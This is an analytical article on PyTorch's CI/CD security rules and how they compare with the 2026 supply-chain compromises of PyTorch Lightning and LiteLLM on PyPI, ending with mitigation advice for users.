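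Meta paid on 15 December, after 128 days. The bounty was $5,000, plus 10% for the late payment. The total was little more than half of what Young had received for getting onto a single runner. Meta also explained what PyTorch had changed and offered a call, which the researchers declined because by then they were tired of dealing with PyTorch.

Nobody outside the project established whether the October fix was adequate. The researchers called PyTorch's fixes "questionable" but also wrote that they hadn't studied the new setup closely enough to judge it. Their complaint about slow communication is better supported. Meta took 68 days to tell them about a fix, though PyTorch may have fixed the vulnerability sooner.

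The researchers preferred GitHub's stricter approval setting, which covers every outside collaborator and is standard advice. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends it in its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* for public projects that insist on self-hosted runners, along with ephemeral machines. The Apache Software Foundation, home to many open-source projects, requires approval by default for anyone who isn't a committer (someone with write access). In January 2024 the researchers reported that PyTorch had chosen a set of layered controls instead of the stricter setting.

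### The rules PyTorch wrote down

Later in 2024, PyTorch's maintainers added "CI/CD security principles" to the project's security policy, in a change titled *Document CI/CD security philosophy*. The same text shipped with version 2.6 in January 2025. Its approval rule for non-members is very close to the researchers' remedy, although the maintainers say the rule is meant to stop strangers from misusing expensive GPUs.

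| Rule | Step it blocks | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members need approval to run workflows | Getting onto a test machine after one merged typo fix | A maintainer approves a disguised change |
| Release builds and uploads run only on ephemeral runners | Waiting on a reused machine for a release build | Someone tampers with the source before the build |
| Release builds start from scratch | Planting altered code in a shared build cache | Someone tampers with a tool the build uses |
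| Uploads run only from protected branches | Starting an upload job on an intruder's own branch to steal its credentials | Someone steals an administrator's account |
| Credentials for PyPI and the stable index stay out of GitHub | Stealing them through a workflow | Someone steals them from the person who uploads releases |
| No packages on GitHub's release page | Replacing a genuine download there | An intruder adds a fake download and users trust it |

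The rules on protected branches and upload credentials matter most. An intruder with a job's temporary token can no longer collect upload credentials by running a job on a new branch, which is how the researchers got them in 2023. Even with further access, an intruder would not find the credentials for stable releases, because a person has to supply them by hand. A similar rule requires the merge bot's jobs to run on ephemeral runners in a restricted environment.

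PyTorch bans packages on its release page because anyone with write access can overwrite files there. The ban is weaker than it looks, since it only stops PyTorch from publishing packages there, and an intruder with write access could still attach one.

The principles also leave two gaps:

- **Temporary tokens.** PyTorch may limit these tokens' write access in individual workflow files, but the principles don't require it.
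- **Nightly builds.** The rule about keeping credentials out of GitHub covers PyPI, the stable index and conda, another package manager. Nightly builds come out every day, presumably without anyone typing in a password, so their upload job must be able to get credentials automatically. The people who install them are the group that torchtriton hit.

### What PyTorch still accepts

PyTorch still reuses some test machines. An intruder could leave a program waiting on one of them, so the maintainers say they don't rely on GitHub's repository secrets.

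Test jobs also share a cache of compiled code so that each job doesn't have to compile everything again. A hostile job could corrupt that cache. PyTorch therefore tells contributors not to publish the files that test jobs produce or run them anywhere with access to private information. Those files usually remain available for about two weeks after a pull request closes, so developers who try a colleague's test build are taking a risk.

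Both trade-offs are reasonable, because reusing machines keeps expensive GPUs busy and a full compile for every test would slow down thousands of contributors. Any damage should be limited to testing as long as PyTorch keeps credentials away from those machines and never releases what they build. PyTorch has to enforce both rules constantly, because one carelessly written workflow with a powerful token would recreate much of the 2023 problem.

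PyTorch's readiness to give regular contributors write access is harder to defend. These contributors can create branches in the main repository and run workflows without approval, and so can anyone who steals one of their tokens. The approval rule keeps out strangers, but its value depends on how well many contributors protect their accounts. PyTorch limits the damage a stolen token can do by protecting its main and release branches. The Apache Software Foundation advises projects to consider compromised committer accounts as well as outside attackers, and both of the 2026 attacks described below involved stolen credentials.

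### What has changed since 2024

In September 2024 the project moved its CI/CD system to the Linux Foundation, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *Working Groups*. A CI Infrastructure group, limited to organisations in the higher membership tiers, now maintains it, and a separate Security group is open to the community. In February 2026 the PyTorch Foundation reported that it had expanded monitoring and logging and was moving PyTorch's download site to the content delivery company Cloudflare.

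Better monitoring could help, since the researchers had deleted the logs of their own workflow runs, but the Foundation presents it mainly as a way to keep the system reliable. The Foundation's plan to spread testing across several cloud providers and the move to Cloudflare also give it more accounts to protect.

GitHub fixed a different security flaw in December 2025. Some workflows that respond to pull requests can access secrets, and an outsider could aim a pull request at an old branch that still contained a vulnerable version of such a workflow. GitHub now always uses the default branch's version, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions*. This wouldn't have stopped Stawinski and Khan, who started with an ordinary workflow that had no access to secrets.

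PyPI made a more relevant change in November 2024, when it began accepting signed attestations (PyPI, 2024). An attestation is a signed statement about where a package came from, such as the repository that produced it. Attestations build on Trusted Publishing, which lets a project register a particular workflow with PyPI so that the workflow can upload packages without a long-lived token. PyPI's *attestation internals* explains that the signer must match the registered publisher, for example a file called `release.yml` on a project's main branch.

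PyTorch's principles don't mention attestations, and its release process doesn't suit them well. Attestations normally come from an automated upload, but PyTorch deliberately has a person supply the credentials for stable releases. The security company Trail of Bits runs a tracker, *Are we PEP 740 yet?*, that shows which of the 360 most downloaded packages on PyPI have attestations for their latest release. Anyone who wants to rely on an attestation for PyTorch would need to check the specific file they plan to install.

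### PyTorch Lightning, April 2026

PyTorch Lightning is a library that simplifies training with PyTorch, maintained by a separate company, Lightning AI. On 30 April 2026, someone published two malicious versions of its `lightning` package, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, on PyPI. The package had more than 11 million downloads a month. The malicious code ran as soon as a program imported the package, and looked for GitHub tokens, cloud keys and credentials for publishing JavaScript packages.

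The attacker apparently never touched Lightning's build system. In *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, Costa found no matching release or workflow run on GitHub, and the files came from a computer with different versions of Python and its packaging tools than the build system uses. Lightning's normal process also publishes three related packages within seconds of each other, but this time only one appeared. The project uploaded its packages with a long-lived PyPI token, so anyone who stole the token could have published from anywhere.

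Nobody has publicly established how the attacker got in. In May, Lightning AI's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) still described the cause as under investigation. Costa thinks the attacker could have used a leaked token, a hijacked maintainer account or a compromised workstation.

Most of PyTorch's rules would not have helped here, because ephemeral runners, clean builds and protected branches can't stop someone who builds a package on their own machine and uploads it with valid credentials. Keeping the upload token out of GitHub would have helped only if the attacker stole it from GitHub. If the attacker got it from a maintainer's laptop, PyTorch's approach would have been no safer, since someone has to hold the credentials for a manual upload.

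If Lightning AI had used Trusted Publishing for the compromised package, as it already did for torchmetrics, the thief would have had no long-lived token to steal. An attacker could still take over a maintainer's PyPI account and create a new token, or take over the registered workflow and publish without one, so Costa overstates the protection by calling it "a structural guarantee".

The attacker may also have controlled part of the project's GitHub presence. When a researcher opened an issue to warn users, an account associated with the project closed it within about a minute and posted a meme that read "SILENCE DEVELOPER".

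### LiteLLM, October 2026

LiteLLM gives programs a single way to call more than 100 language-model services. In March 2026, attackers used a stolen token to upload malicious versions of it to PyPI. According to Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, LiteLLM's developers then moved releases to a separate repository, adopted Trusted Publishing and began signing their container images (ready-to-run copies of the software). An attacker got past all of these measures in October.

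Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account:

1. In May, an employee accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. The company removed the file and identified the key as needing replacement, but never revoked it.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the company's whole GitHub organisation. GitHub's two-factor login didn't help, because the token had been issued after that check.
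3. The attacker created branches in internal repositories and ran workflows that extracted more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. They tried to get a change to the release repository approved in the normal way. When that failed, they used the owner's token to switch off the protections, and pointed the release process at their own copy of the code.
5. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it.

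LiteLLM's own system built the malicious version 1.107.0 and published it on 21 October to PyPI, where it stayed for less than two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads and found that someone was testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). As with torchtriton, downloads by automated systems make the number of victims uncertain.

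PyTorch's approval rule wouldn't have stopped this attacker, who was using insiders' accounts. Clean, ephemeral build machines wouldn't have helped either, because they would have compiled the attacker's code. Branch protection slowed the attacker down until they used the owner's token to remove it. An administrator's token could be just as dangerous at PyTorch.

Keeping secrets out of GitHub would have given the attacker less to gain from the third step. It might not have protected the release, since Wang accepts that the attacker could have removed the approval requirement with the owner's token alone. The attacker probably used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention.

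PyTorch's best defence against such an attack is that maintainers upload stable versions to PyPI manually, so someone who controlled its entire GitHub organisation would still lack the credentials to publish one. They could try to slip malicious code into a release candidate and wait for a maintainer to publish it. But candidates spend weeks in testing, which gives people time to notice, whereas nightly builds have no comparable delay.

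The 2026 Lightning case supports replacing long-lived tokens with Trusted Publishing, but the LiteLLM case from the same year shows the danger of letting GitHub publish without a credential held outside GitHub. PyTorch's choice makes sense for stable releases, which are rare enough that a manual step is tolerable. LiteLLM also had a physical safeguard but dropped it when the team wanted to release more often.

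### What users can do

Waiting a few days before installing a new release would have avoided both 2026 packages, which PyPI removed or blocked within hours. It would have been less reliable against torchtriton, which was available for about five days. Waiting also delays security fixes. After the October attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.106.2 or earlier, but it was also due to disclose a separate vulnerability on 27 October, according to Park.

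Users can also record the exact version and fingerprint of every package they install. Those who did so were protected against version 1.107.0 until they chose to update. But a malicious new release also has a valid fingerprint, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* points out.

Attestations fill part of that gap. If a project normally provides them and a new release has none, users should find out why before installing it. That check wouldn't have exposed the malicious Lightning packages, because the genuine ones had no attestations either. Checking the publisher's identity wouldn't have exposed the October LiteLLM release, because it came from the project's real release system.

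Comparing the LiteLLM package with its public source code would have worked better. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) identifies three files in the package that were not in the public repository. But four of the five other differences were harmless edits that also appeared in genuine releases, so an automatic comparison would raise false alarms. This method suits security companies and large organisations more than individual users.

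PyTorch's rules forbid publishing prebuilt packages on its GitHub release page, so users have reason to distrust any that appear there. They can also try nightly builds on a machine or in a container that holds no valuable keys.

Anyone who has installed a malicious release should assume the thief has every credential the computer could reach, and replace them all from a different machine. The LiteLLM malware ran whenever Python started, including when someone used pip to remove it, so Park tells victims to delete the malicious files before running pip. Deleting those files may not remove everything, because the malware also contacted a server every hour for new code to run. Lightning AI gave its users the safer advice to rebuild affected systems from a known clean state.
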